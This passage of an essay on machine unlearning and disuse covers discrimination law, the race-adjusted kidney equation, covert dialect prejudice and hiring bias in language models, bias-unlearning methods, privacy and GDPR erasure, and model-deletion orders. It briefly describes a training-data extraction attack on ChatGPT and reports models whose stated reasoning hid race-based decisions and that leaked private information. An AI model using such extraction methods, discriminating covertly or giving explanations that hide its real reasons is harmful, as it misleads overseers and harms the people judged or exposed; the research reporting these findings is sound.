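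Madva, in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, rejects Gendler's choice between ignorance and bias. Someone who had erased all knowledge of stereotypes could not recognise when a stereotype was harming somebody. Madva argues that people should instead keep this knowledge but recall it only when it is relevant, which is the human equivalent of disuse. In some experiments, people have to tell weapons from harmless objects very quickly, and many mistake a harmless object for a weapon more often when a Black, Latino or Muslim person is holding it, although the holder's identity is irrelevant to the task. Madva cites research in which people with a lasting commitment to fairness showed less bias.

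### What discrimination law forbids

Discrimination law also mostly lets people know a statistic but restricts what they do with it. In EU law, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin or sex. *Indirect discrimination* means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. American lawyers call these *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*.

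A true statistic is usually no defence against a claim of direct discrimination. In *Manhart* (1978), an employer in Los Angeles made women pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held the practice illegal, since many women do not live longer than the average man. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's highest court struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Both rulings restricted how such statistics could be used, without requiring anyone to forget them.

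*Griggs* (1971) is the classic American case on disparate impact. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. Because the requirements applied to everyone regardless of race, deleting race from the company's records would not have changed who was excluded.

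Both rules apply whichever group is disadvantaged. In *Ames* (2025), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim of disparate treatment. An executive order in April 2025 told US federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant is suing a company whose software screens applications for many employers. A federal court in California held in July 2024 that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let other applicants over 40 join the claim that the software disadvantages older people.

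According to Marino and colleagues, the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and may require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce the risk of large-scale discrimination. They think developers should measure success by results, such as whether a system works equally well for different groups. A developer could meet that standard without removing anything.

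Some unfair treatment falls outside these laws. Makovska and colleagues note that lists of protected traits often omit veterans and displaced people. The woman in Lviv may therefore have an ethical complaint without a legal one.

### The kidney formula

In medicine, a true statistic can be built into a formula, and the formula can then become out of date. Doctors seldom measure directly how fast someone's kidneys filter blood. They estimate it from the person's age and sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. An equation that many American laboratories adopted after 2009 also included race. For a man whose creatinine level $c$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

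$$141\times\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\quad(\times\,1.159\ \text{if he is Black})$$

The factor of 1.159 came from research in which Black participants had, on average, a higher measured filtration rate than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.38, the equation gives a rate of about 55 if the laboratory has not recorded him as Black. If it has, the result is $55\times1.159$, or about 64. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60 for at least three months, so with the same blood test, a man could get the diagnosis if he is not recorded as Black but appear to be above the threshold if he is. The diagnosis can affect which drugs doctors prescribe and whether they refer him to a specialist.

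In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a new equation without race, and a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended it. For the same man it is

$$142\times\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

This gives about 59 whatever his race. The change reduced accuracy. In the 2021 data, the old equation overestimated the true rate by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Puddifoot (2019) describes more generally how people who choose to treat everyone alike may make judgements that do not reflect how traits are distributed across a population. Here too, better evidence about the individual reduces the conflict. If the laboratory also measures cystatin C, another substance in the blood, it can estimate the rate more accurately than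 from creatinine alone, without using race.

A model that still uses the 2009 equation gives everyone an outdated answer, since even the man whom the laboratory has not recorded as Black should get 59, not 55. For a Black patient the answer is also discriminatory, because it would be different if he were white and otherwise the same. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine medical questions, five times each, and all four sometimes gave answers that relied on discredited ideas about race. Replacing the old equation with the 2021 one fixes both problems.

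However, deleting everything about the old equation would do harm. Suppose a Black patient's file from 2018 gives a rate of 64, and a new test gives 59, so his kidneys seem to have got worse. A model that retains information about the old factor can explain that the difference may come entirely from the change of equation. The factor also affected transplants. Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time once their rate is 20 or lower, and the factor turned a Black patient's 18 into 21. In 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to find Black patients who had lost waiting time in this way and restore it, and more than 14,000 patients gained time in the first year. To find them, the hospitals had to work out how the old equation had changed each patient's results. A model should therefore be able to explain the 2009 equation but should not use it to assess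 a patient.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Training a model not to express prejudice does not necessarily stop prejudice from affecting its decisions. Hofmann and colleagues showed this for an earlier generation of models, up to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave the models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. A pair might be "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, they asked the models what the writer of each text was like, what job the writer might have, and what a court should decide about them.

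When the researchers asked openly about Black people, the newer models mostly chose favourable adjectives. When only the dialect differed, the same models linked speakers of African American English with adjectives such as "aggressive" and "lazy", and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the dialect's speakers and 62.1% of the others. In invented murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of the dialect's speakers and 22.8% of the others to death rather than life imprisonment. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, had made the open stereotypes more favourable but had not reduced the prejudice against the dialect.

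Developers had changed the models' statements about a group without changing how the models treated people who seemed to belong to it. Testing only the models' stated opinions of Black people would have missed this.

### Telling a model to ignore race, and making it do so

The simplest way to stop a model from using a trait is to tell it not to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in hiring. They gave models real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

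When the prompt contained little else, the instructions worked. In the four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the employer wanted only candidates in the top 10%.

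All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same after they deleted those remarks. A white man with the same résumé still had a lower chance of an interview, so there is ground for a complaint even though the favoured groups have often suffered discrimination. These results contrast with those of the dialect experiment, possibly because models react to an obvious sign of race as developers have trained them to, and to a less obvious one as their training texts suggest. Neither study tested this explanation.

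Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered only the candidate's apparent race or gender, and neither appeared in the model's reasoning. Removing names would not be enough to prevent the bias. When the researchers removed direct signs of race and added membership of a college's alumni network, several open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. This evidence is less direct, because college names may also suggest other things, such as prestige.

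Karvonen and Marks then changed what happened inside the four open models. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction $u$ that corresponds to race. They did the same for gender. For every new input, they then moved the point $v$ along this direction until it was halfway between the two groups:

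$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction $u$, which has length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the average positions of the two groups. Suppose the points have only two coordinates, the first represents race, and the groups' average positions are 3 and −1, so $b=1$. Two résumés that differ only in the name might start at $(3,4)$ and $(-1,4)$. The change moves both to $(1,4)$, so everything the model calculates from there is the same for both candidates. The second coordinate, which might represent programming experience, does not change.

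With this change, the gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. It also worked for the college names, although the researchers had found the direction using simple artificial texts that did not signal race through colleges. They had first tried setting the position along the direction to zero, but the Gemma 3 models could then no longer give usable answers. Moving it to the midpoint did much less damage. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 79.9% to 79.8% for Mistral Small 24B and from 73.2% to 69.5% for Gemma 3 12B, the largest drop.

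Karvonen and Marks aimed for disuse rather than removal of what the models had learned about race and gender. Their change leaves the parameters alone and takes effect only while the model is running, so a developer could switch it on for hiring and leave it off when someone asks about the history of segregation. However, it covered only two races and two genders, and the résumés did not come with detailed job descriptions. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet does not have.

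### Unlearning stereotypes directly

Other researchers try to weaken the stereotypes in the model's parameters. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses StereoSet, a collection whose items each contain a stereotypical sentence, an opposite one and one that makes no sense in the context. The *stereotype score* is the percentage of items for which a model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than the opposite one, so 50 means no overall preference. The *language score* is the percentage for which it gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than the meaningless one.

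The BiasUnlearn method lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences with NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent, and trains the model to keep sentences that express the opposite. It also penalises changes in how the model handles unrelated text. If the score for one kind of bias, such as gender, falls below 50 during training, the program swaps the forget and retain sets to keep the model from developing the opposite prejudice. The results for Llama 3 8B show how much damage other methods can do.

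| Method | Stereotype score (50 means no preference) | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7 | – |
| Further training on the opposite sentences | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias, which uses prompts | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| BiasEdit, which uses model editing | 45.2 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 |

BiasUnlearn depends heavily on its safeguards. In an experiment with GPT-2 Large, an older model, the language score was 93.0 with all the safeguards in place, but removing the training on opposite sentences lowered it to 57.7. Removing the penalty for changes to unrelated text lowered the stereotype score to 43.1, so the model began to prefer the opposite of the stereotypes.

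In November 2026, Makovska and colleagues applied BiasUnlearn and a second unlearning method to six newer models. They had written 120 stereotypical claims about veterans and displaced people and turned them into 1,007 sets of three sentences in Ukrainian, which were then translated into English. Before unlearning, four of the six models preferred the stereotypes about at least one of the groups in Ukrainian, while most of the English scores were close to balance. Gemma 3 12B, for example, preferred the stereotype about displaced people 73.9% of the time in Ukrainian and 50.8% in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed this bias.

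The researchers trained 48 versions, one for each combination of model, group, language and method, and tested them on claims that had not appeared in training. The stereotype score fell in 46 of them, but it often fell too far. Gemma 3 12B's score for veterans in Ukrainian went from 77.5 to 26.6 with BiasUnlearn and to 58.1 with the other method. Only 13 of the 48 versions ended up closer to 50, the balanced score, than they started. Many had started near balance, and the training pushed them away from it.

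Whether a score below 50 is a problem depends on the sentences. One pair sets "All veterans have PTSD" against a sentence saying that veterans' mental health varies. The second sentence is true, and a good model should prefer it every time. Another pair sets the claim that military experience makes veterans commit crimes against the claim that it encourages them to obey the law. Both are generalisations, and a model that learns to prefer the second has acquired a new bias. Both pairs count the same way towards the score, so it can't be used to tell a correction from an opposite stereotype.

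Makovska and colleagues also tested the models on questions about particular people. In one question, a displaced tenant and a tenant who is not displaced have moved out of furnished flats, and the model has to identify who damaged the furniture. If the text does not give the answer, the model should answer that there is not enough information. Unlearning barely changed the answers in 46 of the 48 versions, even where it had changed the preference for sentences by 40 points or more. Most of the models had shown little bias on these questions to begin with, so there was not much to improve. But the result shows that a large change in a model's sentence preferences may have almost no effect on its judgements about people, which are what the woman in Lviv cares about.

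Making a model unlearn stereotypes in one language may not be enough if people use it in many. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the effect on another language depends on which language researchers used for the unlearning and how similarly the model represents the two. The paper also warns that models start with different biases in different languages, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect has carried over.

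### When disuse is better than removal

Disuse is the better remedy when the information is true, has legitimate uses and does harm only in certain decisions. The old kidney equation, the figures on rent arrears and knowledge of stereotypes all meet these conditions. For example, a model that had never learned that people accuse displaced tenants of damaging flats could not help such a tenant recognise the prejudice in a landlord's letter.

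It is also hard to say what a developer should remove in such cases. Marino and colleagues observe that a broad idea such as non-discrimination involves latent information, which has no clear forget set. Hine and colleagues consider removing a whole feature, such as race or gender, from a model that sorts people into categories. They call this a radical solution because the model can then no longer use the feature for any purpose. In one experiment, removing a feature affected up to 40% of the data points. A hospital that removed race from its model could not use the model to find the patients who had lost waiting time.

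A model should not rely on a false generalisation in any decision, so the developer should correct it rather than only stop the model from using it in particular decisions. Before training the next model, the developer can also delete documents that only repeat the generalisation. If the model presents a slanted selection of facts, the developer should add more information, either in the training data or through retrieval.

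Even when the right remedy is for the model to stop using certain traits, the developer has to decide which traits those are and then check that the model ignores them. The check should use pairs of applications that differ only in the trait, with prompts as detailed as the ones employers or landlords write, in every language they use. Comparing how real applicants fare also requires knowing which group each belongs to, so a developer may need to keep data that the model must not use.

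Stopping a model from using a piece of information does not prevent indirect discrimination either. Suppose the landlord's model takes no account of displacement but gives extra points to anyone who has lived at the same address for five years. Neither the woman who fled nor most other displaced applicants will get those points. The model already ignores where she comes from, so requiring it to do so would not help her. The landlord would have to change the rule, for example by asking applicants for proof that they paid their previous rent.

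## What does a privacy claim require a model to forget?

A developer can answer a complaint about falsehood, but not one about privacy, by showing that the statement is true. Suppose Ines, who has epilepsy, once asked about a drug on a public patients' forum under her own name. A developer trains a model on the forum, and her employer later learns of her illness from the model. Since the information is correct, she can ask only that her employer not get it from the model. What privacy is supposed to protect partly determines whether the developer must remove the influence of her post or only prevent the model from outputting information about her.

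### Control over information, and the setting it came from

One influential theory treats privacy as control. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, defined it in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Ines chose to tell the forum's readers, but nobody asked her about training a model. On this view, she has a complaint even if the model never mentions her, and withdrawing her permission should end every use of the post, which calls for removal in the strict sense.

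Deciding who should control information is hard when it concerns several people. If Ines's sister replied on the forum that their mother had seizures too, the three women might each want something different done with that sentence. Bogen and colleagues raise this problem for photographs. Someone who wants pictures of herself out of a training set might mean only portraits, or family photos as well, or also pictures where she is in the background.

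The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different theory, *contextual integrity*, in 2004. Every transfer of information has a sender, a recipient, a person it concerns, a type of information, and terms such as confidentiality. Each social setting has its own norms for these, and a transfer violates privacy when it breaks them. A doctor may discuss a patient's seizures with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. These norms matter more than whether the information was secret. People read the public forum to compare treatments, not to vet their staff, so passing its contents to an employer could still violate privacy.

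Under this theory, a model could keep what it learned from Ines's post about the drug's side effects and give that information to other patients, but it should not reveal to her employer that she takes the drug. This calls for disuse or suppression that depends on who is asking and why, which a chatbot often cannot determine. In 2023 Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models on situations built from Nissenbaum's theory, and GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in settings where people would not have. Newer models may well do better, but they still have to infer the setting from the conversation. Contextual integrity can also support removal. If the forum's members understood that nobody would copy their posts for commercial use, training on the posts broke the norms, regardless of what the model outputs afterwards.

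In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad add that people also have an interest in not being defined indefinitely by old information, which is close to Basu's duty to forget. The EU's best-known ruling on forgetting, in the Costeja González case that Basu discusses, was about such information.

### What Google had to stop showing

The newspaper La Vanguardia printed the two auction notices about Costeja González in January and March 1998, on the orders of Spain's labour ministry, which wanted to attract bidders. In 2010, long after settling his debts, he complained to the Spanish data protection authority. He wanted the newspaper to remove or change the pages, or hide them from search engines, and Google to stop showing them in its results.

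The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. Google went to court, and in May 2014 the EU's highest court ruled on the case, known as *Google Spain*. It held that a search engine is responsible for its own use of personal data, separately from the websites it links to. Anyone who searches for a name gets a structured profile of that person, put together from details that would otherwise be scattered and hard to find. The court also held that accurate information, lawfully published, can become irrelevant or excessive over time. Costeja González did not have to show that the links had harmed him. A person's rights generally outweigh both the search engine's business interests and the public's interest in finding the pages by searching for that person's name, though the balance can be different for public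 figures.

The ruling behind the phrase "right to be forgotten" required suppression rather than removal. The order covered only the list of results for his name. The newspaper pages stayed online, and people could still find them by searching for other words. Bogen and colleagues point out that a 2019 ruling limited Google's duty to the versions of its search engine for EU countries, and did not necessarily require it to delete anything from its underlying storage.

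The control theory explains this result poorly, because Costeja González had never controlled the notices. Contextual integrity explains it better, because the notices were meant to find bidders for one auction, and by 2010 they were reaching people who only wanted to know who he was.

A chatbot that answers the question "Who is Mario Costeja González?" produces the same kind of profile in prose. An equivalent remedy would leave the debts out of answers about him but allow them in answers about other subjects, such as auction notices in the 1990s. Google can do this by removing a link from the results for his name. A chatbot's developer would need a filter that distinguishes between these kinds of questions, since a block on his name, like the ones in ChatGPT, would block too much. The remedy would also come too late for him, because the ruling made the debts famous.

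### When the GDPR gives a right to erasure

In 2018, the GDPR replaced the law applied in *Google Spain*. Its Article 17 gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in six situations.

| A person can demand erasure when | An example from AI training |
|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose | A firm fills a post but keeps the applications to train a screening model |
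| The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis | A user who let a developer train on her chats changes her mind |
| The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue | Ines objects to the use of her forum post |
| The company used the data unlawfully | A developer trained on private messages without a legal basis |
| Another law requires erasure | A national law limits how long a clinic may keep the files it trains on |
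| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | A teenager used a diary app whose owner trains a model |

There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression. For models trained on web pages, the third situation matters most, because developers usually do not ask for consent. They rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis with a three-step test that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the developer must need the data, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. This last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, given where they posted something, which privacy settings the site offered,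 and whether they know the information is online. Ines has a fairly good case on this step because, although her post was public, it was about her health and she wrote it for other patients.

If she objects, she must give reasons related to her own situation, and the developer must then stop using the post unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It has to act without undue delay and tell her what it has done within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. No developer retrains a large model for one person in that time, but it could immediately delete the post from its dataset and filter the model's answers about her, then leave her data out of the next model. Hutson and colleagues think regulators might accept this delay, and perhaps a reasonable effort instead of perfect forgetting, but authorities have given no definitive guidance on either. Whether the filter is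 enough in the meantime depends on whether the old model itself contains her personal data.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, holds that no large language model contains personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), bases this on how text is split into tokens. Before training, a program cuts the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters capture only how these tokens relate to others, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü", and the name appears nowhere among them. EU courts have treated exam answers, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, which a token like "ller" does not.

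The authority acknowledges that researchers have got models to reproduce training data, but replies that EU law counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Such an attack takes expertise and money and may be illegal in Germany, and the attacker needs the original training data to check whether an output is real or invented.

If the argument about tokens were right, a telephone directory would contain no personal data, since no single digit in it relates to anyone. Whether something contains personal data depends on what people can read from the whole. The authority also rejects a comparison with encrypted files, because no key turns the parameters back into the complete training data. That is true, but a model can reveal one person's address without revealing everyone else's.

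The argument about effort is better, but it was already doubtful when the paper appeared. Eight months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which made it start reciting training text. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with names and contact details, and confirmed them against public web pages rather than OpenAI's own data. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

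Others disagree with Hamburg outright. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some models do store personal data, because developers train them on web data that contains a lot of it and larger models memorise more. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

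The EDPB took a position in between after the Irish authority asked for its opinion. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

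Whether a likelihood is significant depends on how often people can try. Suppose a model gives Ines's correct telephone number once in every thousand times it is asked. Someone who asks a thousand times has a chance of $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of getting the number at least once, but would have trouble telling it apart from hundreds of wrong ones. If the model is right one time in ten, asking fifty times will produce the number about five times, and it will stand out if the wrong guesses vary. Hamburg's argument about effort may be right when the rate is one in a thousand, but it fails when the rate is one in ten.

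The law firm VISCHER suggests in *Language models with and without personal data* that the prompt makes a person identifiable, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is likely to use such a prompt in a given application. The same model might then contain personal data when used for a people-search service but not when used to translate washing-machine manuals.

The EDPB's test is based on whether anyone is likely to get personal data out of the model, while the researchers' definition of unlearning is based on whether a document still influences it. A model could pass the EDPB's test even if Ines's post still slightly affected millions of its parameters, so a developer would not always need exact removal. But a filter that hid the information would not make the model itself anonymous if people could get around the filter or obtain the parameters.

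Whether a model contains personal data also affects what happens after unlawful training. If it does, the EDPB wants authorities to judge case by case whether the developer may go on using it. Another company that deploys the model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully, with a more thorough check where the risk is greater. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training does not count against its later use. Hamburg holds that unlawful training does not count against the later use of any language model, and it requires no proof of anonymity.

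These differences may persist. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, predicted that national authorities would diverge. It counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion.

In September 2024, California's governor signed an amendment to the state's Consumer Privacy Act which provides that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems that can output it. This contradicts Hamburg's view, but the act's right to deletion is narrow. The act excludes much information that people have made public themselves, and the right covers only what a business collected from the person who asks. It would help someone whose chats a developer had used for training, but probably not Ines, whose post the developer copied from a public website.

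The European Commission moved in the other direction in November 2025, when it proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under this definition, information about a person would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying that person, even if someone else does. The Commission relied on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. It cannot become law unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Even then, it might do little for the developer of a general chatbot, because users identify people by typing in their names.

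### Guessing what nobody told the model

Suppose the developer does everything Ines could ask for and retrains the model without her post. Her employer then types that she does not drive, avoids flashing lights and has twice left work suddenly, and asks what might be wrong with her. The model suggests epilepsy. Bogen and colleagues describe cases like this, where a model combines what it learned from similar people with details in the question.

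Invented numbers show why the deletion made no difference. Suppose 1% of adults have epilepsy, and the employer's description fits 60% of them but only 1.2% of everyone else. The probability that Ines has epilepsy is then

$$\frac{0.6\times0.01}{0.6\times0.01+0.012\times0.99}\approx 33.56\%$$

If the 60% came from 2,000 patients in the training data, 1,200 of whom fit the description, leaving out Ines changes it to 1,199 out of 1,999, or 59.98%. The probability falls to 33.55%. This deletion fully meets the definition of exact unlearning.

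Deleting a person's data from a model can expose that person. Hutson and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which an attacker compared a model before and after a deletion. In some cases, the attacker could tell with more confidence than from the original model alone that a particular person's record had been in the training data. If all the records came from an epilepsy clinic, that would reveal the person's illness. Developers can make the comparison harder by deleting many people's data at once, but each person then has to wait longer for the deletion.

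Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, who work on the mathematics of privacy, would say that the guess about Ines leaked nothing about her from the training data. In their example, a smoker's insurance premium goes up because a study has shown that smoking causes cancer. The study may have harmed him, but it would have done so whether or not he took part, so it did not violate his privacy. The employer also supplied every fact about Ines. A friend with medical training might have made the same guess, and nobody thinks that friend should forget what epilepsy is. Bogen and colleagues note that if someone objects that a developer used her data without consent, later inferences may not matter, provided they rest on data that the developer and the user were allowed to use.

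For Ines, though, it makes little difference where the information came from, because her employer now suspects what she wanted to keep from him. On the control theory, she has lost control because of choices that other patients made about their own data. She can also complain under contextual integrity, since the model turned what colleagues can see at work into a medical suspicion. Some law also protects inferred information. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

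The second set of arguments seems stronger about the model's answer, and the first about its knowledge. The suggestion is objectionable because it goes to Ines's employer. If she described her own symptoms, the same suggestion might send her to a doctor, and nobody would call it a breach. The developer should therefore leave the medical knowledge alone and train the model not to speculate about the health of a named person who is not in the conversation. If the system has stored its guess in a file about her, it should delete the guess, as with any other record.

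This remedy is easy to get around. The employer can ask about "a colleague" instead, get the same answer and apply it to Ines. The developer can't tell whom he means, and a model that refused to discuss any third person's symptoms couldn't help parents worried about a sick child.

### Orders to delete records and models

A regulator can order a company that has broken the rules to delete the records, stop using them, or destroy what it made from them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest with the third remedy, which lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC mostly relies on its power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices.

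The FTC's first well-known order of this kind concerned Everalbum's photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for many users without asking, after saying it would not, and had kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data it had derived without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

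In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government said they had collected children's data without parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models built on it.

The third case was about harm from using a face recognition system as well as the data. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used it to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said staff had followed, searched and accused customers because of false matches. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them.

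Deleting a model, unlike unlearning, makes it certain that the model no longer holds the information. But Hutson and colleagues warn that a company may already have used the model to train a smaller copy or built it into other products, and they think deletion orders should cover these too. They explain the reason for such orders with the legal scholar Tiffany Li's term "algorithmic shadow", meaning the trace that data leave in a model. A company that only had to delete the data would keep the advantage it gained from them, and so would have less reason to obey the law in the first place.

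The three companies had to give up systems built for narrow tasks, not general-purpose language models, and a large part of the data behind those systems was tainted. Deleting a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use because of a few unlawful documents among billions would be far more drastic.

European regulators have tried to stop such data from reaching the model at all. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over the previous three months. More often, the DPC discusses products with companies before launch, through a voluntary process described in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. The DPC had dealt with about 180 AI products and services, from companies including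 Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). Most of these discussions ended in recommendations, not orders.

Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the decisions in this supervisory work involved transparency, or what people were told. Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC insisted that a company must tell people before it uses their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. This matters for erasure too, because people can't object to training they don't know about.

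AI agents make that problem worse. If a friend of Ines connects an agent to his email, it can read what she wrote to him about her seizures, and she will probably never know. On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) said that several companies had planned to train models on data their agents took from private messages, but had committed not to. It called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data such as health information, though talks on that continue. The DPC will have to check that the companies keep these promises, but if they do, nobody will need to remove those messages from a model later.

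### Matching the remedy to the wrong

Hutson and colleagues propose that remedies after training should be more severe when the harm is greater or the violation more serious. For everyday risks, an output filter may be enough. If a company used a limited set of data unlawfully, a regulator could order it to unlearn that set and keep records that an auditor can check. When a deletion carries particular legal weight, the company should use exact or certified methods. Deleting the whole model would be reserved for cases where the unlawful data are widespread or the company can't separate them from the rest.

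A settlement could link these steps by requiring a company to remove someone's data if feasible and otherwise delete the model. This would give companies a strong reason to build models from which data can be removed. Hutson and colleagues also draw on Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a legal scholar who wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy would work.

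They acknowledge that there is no agreed test of whether a model has forgotten something, so a company could run an unlearning program, report success and still have a model that reveals the data. They want orders to state that an output filter does not count as erasure. They also warn that companies might collect data carelessly if they think they can unlearn it later. Developers have not prepared most existing language models for exact unlearning, so for those models a regulator would have to choose between an approximate method and full retraining. The threat of deleting a model instead may not be credible if millions of people depend on it.

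The proposal also uses a single scale for the danger to a person and the fault of the company, though one can be high when the other is low. Suppose a model gives out the address of a woman who is hiding from a violent ex-husband, and the developer obtained the address lawfully from an old public register. The developer has done little wrong, but she needs the answer blocked within hours, and the address removed from the parameters if anyone can download them. Suppose instead that a company secretly trained on a million people's medical files, but its model reveals nothing about any of them. None of the patients needs an urgent filter, but there is a good case for making the company give up the model. A regulator would do better to ask first what the exposed person needs and decide the company's penalty separately.

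## When does copyright require removal from the model, and not only from its answers?

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images an author chose, but anyone may use the facts, ideas and methods in a work. If Dorian's essay on roses advises readers to prune in late winter, a model that learned this from the essay may tell every gardener who asks, but it may not reproduce his paragraphs without a licence. A remedy for copying therefore has to address only the wording.

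Separating protected expression from generic material takes more work in music. Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5" contains a riff from a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado. The court treated the riff as generic because bass lines of that kind are standard in Cuban piano music. It found the protected expression in the new sung melody, which keeps returning to the same note while the chords beneath it change.

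A developer might infringe copyright at four points: when it copies works to assemble its training data, when training leaves a work in the model's parameters in a form the model can reproduce, when it offers that model to the public, and when the model produces a close copy for someone. An output filter addresses only the last. Rightholders who want the model itself changed usually have to show that the law also forbids holding the work in the parameters, or offering a model that holds it.

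### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

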